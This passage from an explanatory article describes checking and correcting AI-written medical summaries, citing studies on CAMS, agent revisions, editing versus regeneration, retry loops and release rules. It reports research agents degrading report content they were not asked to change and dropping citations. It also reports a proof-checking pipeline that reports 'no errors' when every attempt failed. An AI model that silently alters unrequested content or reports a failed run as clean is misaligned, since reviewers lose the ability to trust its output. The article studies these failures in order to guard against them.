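5. An entailment model checks each sentence in what Guan calls two directions. The cited passages must support the sentence as a whole, and they must also support each small fact in it, so that an unsupported extra clause can't slip through. A failing sentence gets up to two repairs. If it still fails, CAMS deletes it.

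Both directions start from the summary, so neither would reveal a missing confidence interval.

CAMS is useful when sources disagree. In articles about a drug recall, the company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while US investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. An ordinary model's summary mentioned only the supplier. CAMS linked the two claims as contradictory, and its policy in such cases is to report both. On 245 stories where sources disagreed, CAMS reported 61% of the conflicts, while the ordinary model reported 18%.

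### What CAMS guarantees

Guan distinguishes provenance from faithfulness. CAMS guarantees provenance, meaning that every sentence it publishes can be traced to at least one specific passage, however badly the models perform. The links are in a stored table, and a program removes any sentence whose codes don't work. CAMS aims for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, so a sentence such as "The drug reduces falls by 22%" could have a valid link to statement 17 and still misstate it.

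Every claim from CAMS came with a source passage, but human annotators judged only 89% of the claims fully supported. The figure was 82% for Attribute First, an earlier system that also selects source passages before writing, and 68% for the ordinary model.

CAMS was also much better at citing several sources for one fact. In one test, the systems received statements that at least two articles supported and had to find the supporting passages. CAMS found 64% of the sources, and Attribute First found 38%. CAMS's citations were also right more often (75% compared with 61%), so it didn't find more sources simply by citing everything. Without the merging stage, CAMS found only 31% of the sources, so merging seems to be responsible for the gain.

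People also checked each of CAMS's claims in 9 seconds, compared with 31 for the ordinary model's. Most of the saving came from citing shorter passages. Attribute First also does this, and its claims took 14 seconds each. At 9 seconds each, the hospital's 40 claims would take 6 minutes, but checking a trial report would probably take longer, because the annotators saw only the cited words and didn't have to look for conditions elsewhere. CAMS also costs about eight times as much to run as a single call to the model.

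Guan concludes that attaching sources before writing did not in itself make CAMS more accurate. Guan compared CAMS with a version that wrote the summary without codes and looked for sources afterwards. The full system's citations were right 84% of the time and the other version's 79%, which Guan considers close. Attaching sources first did guarantee that every sentence had one, whereas the other version couldn't find a source for 11% of its sentences.

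Guan also lists five ways in which a sentence with a working link can still be wrong. The hospital examples here are invented, while the rates come from tests on news articles:

| What goes wrong | How it might look in the hospital | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim misreads its quotation | "Reduces", from a passage with "may reduce" | 6% of claims after filtering |
| The model fills in missing context wrongly | "It" becomes the name of a different drug | 12% |
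| The link leads to the same words elsewhere | "22%" in a paragraph about another result | 4% |
| The system merges claims that differ | Fewer falls and fewer injuries become one claim | 3% |
| The checker makes a mistake | It approves a sentence that lacks "may" | The model that detects contradictions missed 35% of them |

The last rate is for detecting conflicts between articles, so it is only a rough guide to how well CAMS checks its own sentences. Stage 5 may catch some of the errors in the other rows before publication.

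### A correction is another rewrite

Suppose the pharmacist finds one false claim in the briefing and asks the model to correct it. The model returns a new text, and the pharmacist's check no longer covers anything the model has rewritten.

Regenerating the whole page to fix one false claim could easily leave the hospital no better off. If the model corrupts 2% of claims, the new version will contain 0.8 false claims on average and, assuming errors are independent, have a 55% chance of containing at least one. If the model changes only the false claim, the risk of a new error is about 2%.

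Models damage text that nobody asked them to change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five deep research agents to revise their own reports. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but on average 16–28% of the points a report had covered, depending on the agent, were missing or less complete after the revision. Even when asked for formatting changes, which should leave the content alone, the agents damaged 21% of these points. When Perplexity's agent received only a general request to reflect on and revise its report, it returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

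Later revisions can also undo earlier repairs. Perplexity's agent initially carried out about 90% of the requests it received, but after three rounds of feedback its report met only 66% of them. The agents did less damage when they received several requests at once, so the hospital should send its corrections together.

Chen and colleagues tried having a separate model that was good at following instructions make the revisions. For OpenAI's agent, this reduced the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7% when the feedback was about content. However, the citations were less reliable than when the agent made its own revisions. These systems are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a revised report needs its citations checked again as well as its wording.

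### Editing the flagged claims or starting again

Editing is not always the better choice. Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Remask, Repair*, compared it with regeneration on summaries that later information had made out of date. Their editor blanks out the words that seem wrong and fills the gaps using the updated source. The table gives an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how well the full source supports the summary, and the approximate share of the text that changed:

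| Method | Dialogues: support | Dialogues: text changed | News events: support | News events: text changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the old summary | 0.85 | 0% | 0.54 | 0% |
| Edit the flagged words | 0.88 | 9% | 0.69 | 31% |
| Regenerate the summary | 0.83 | 77% | 0.86 | 87% |

Most of the dialogue summaries were still right, and regenerating them made them slightly worse. In the news events, later reports had changed the death toll, the cause or the outcome, and regeneration clearly worked better. Needless edits also did harm. Editing only the quarter of the dialogue summaries that looked most doubtful gave a score of 0.88, and editing all of them lowered it to 0.86. The models were small and the news events were artificial, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

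If one claim is wrong, the hospital should edit that sentence. If a published correction changes the trial's main result, the hospital should write a new briefing and check all of it.

Editing can also be too cautious to achieve much. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that extracts the claims from a news summary and compares them with the article, Wikipedia and web search results. Two models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim. A third rewrites only the claims with a high rating, and the system then rechecks every claim in the new summary.

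In a test on 100 summaries, the system left all 43 correct ones unchanged. But the average factuality score of the 57 faulty ones rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100, and the overall average from 81 to 82. Human raters reported a larger improvement on a sample of 50, from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, which is hard to explain when the system left most summaries unchanged. Making narrow edits and then rechecking widely is a sensible design, but the system can correct only the errors its checker finds. The hospital should also limit the evidence to the signed list and the trial report, because a repair based on a web page could add a claim that the pharmacist never approved.

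### Retry loops and their limits

Systems that check and repair sentences automatically need a limit on the number of attempts, or a sentence that keeps failing the check could keep them running forever. How they handle a sentence that still fails at the limit is equally important.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use such a loop to find mistakes in mathematical proofs. A model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, so that a checker can examine them one at a time. Another check first compares the rewrite with the original proof. If the rewrite has strengthened a claim or dropped a step, the model receives a list of discrepancies and tries again. It gets three attempts for competition problems and five for research papers.

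The three systems handle the limit differently:

| System | Limit | If the text still fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAMS | Two repairs | It deletes the sentence |
| The news summary editor | Three rounds | It returns the last rewrite without checking it |
| The proof rewriter | Three or five attempts | It passes on the rewrite despite the known discrepancies |

The proof rewriter has another weakness when used on research papers. If none of the five attempts has a usable format, the run reports no errors, just as it would for a flawless paper.

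Passing on a faulty rewrite is less dangerous for proofs because the rewrite only helps find mistakes. A later step compares each suspected mistake with the original proof before giving a verdict on the original. In the hospital, nurses read the rewrite itself, so a text that has failed its check must not go out. Deleting the failed sentence is safer, but it could remove the warning about dizziness. A better fallback is to insert the signed statement word for word and alert the pharmacist.

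A version that passes after several failures also deserves suspicion. Suppose the model gets a difficult sentence wrong nine times out of ten, and the checker catches half of the wrong versions and never rejects a right one. Of 100 attempts, 45 wrong versions and 10 right ones would pass. Retrying will soon produce a version that passes, but it has an 82% chance of being wrong. The software should record the number of attempts and have a person review any sentence that needed more than one or two.

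### A release rule

Even a careful check is useless if someone changes the text afterwards. The hospital can prevent this with a rule in three parts:

1. Save the exact text that the checker approved, together with its checksum, the checker's name and the version of the signed list.
2. After any change, have a program show the differences between the two versions. Recheck every changed passage and every passage that depends on it.
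3. Set up the publishing software to release only a text whose checksum matches an approved version. Any later edit then blocks the release until somebody has checked it.

The passages that depend on a repaired sentence are the easiest to forget. If the pharmacist restores the "may" in the sentence about falls, a recommendation at the bottom of the page might still begin "Because the drug reduces falls", and the Spanish translation still has the old wording. A word such as "this" in the next sentence may now refer to something else.

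Barkallah and colleagues record, for each module of a proof, which other modules' conclusions it uses, and the hospital could keep a simpler record. If every sentence has a marker for each statement it relies on, a program can find all the sentences that use statement 17 when that statement changes. Markers won't reveal every dependency, so after a large change somebody should also read the whole page to check its order and emphasis.

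The checksum has to cover everything the reader sees, including the title, the captions and the subject line of the email announcing the briefing. If an app shortens the title to fit a small screen, the shortened version needs a check too. A matching checksum shows only that the text is the same as the approved version, so it won't catch errors that the check missed.

### How magazines and newspapers do it

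Magazines with their own fact-checkers, such as The New Yorker, follow a similar order. The checker usually starts after most of the editing is done and goes through the draft line by line, using the writer's notes, documents and calls to the people in the story. The writer and editor agree on corrections with the checker, who should also see any later changes to the facts. This is a downstream check that uses the original sources as well as the writer's notes.

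Daily newspapers rarely have time for this. Reporters are mostly responsible for their own facts, and editors question whatever looks doubtful. Xie and Ni point to another traditional safeguard, confirming a claim with several independent sources. That makes the reporter's material more reliable, but it doesn't protect the article from mistakes introduced during editing.

Headlines are the weak point at both. An editor often writes the headline when the article is almost finished, and a website may change it after publication or test several versions. A headline has little room for qualifiers such as "may" or "in adults over 65", and many people read nothing else. Outside companies can also replace it, as Google did with Ars Technica's headline about the Steam Machine, and the publisher's release rules can't prevent that.

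The hospital does control its own titles, so if a manager adds "New drug cuts falls by 22%" above an approved briefing, the software should block the release until the pharmacist has compared the title with statement 17.
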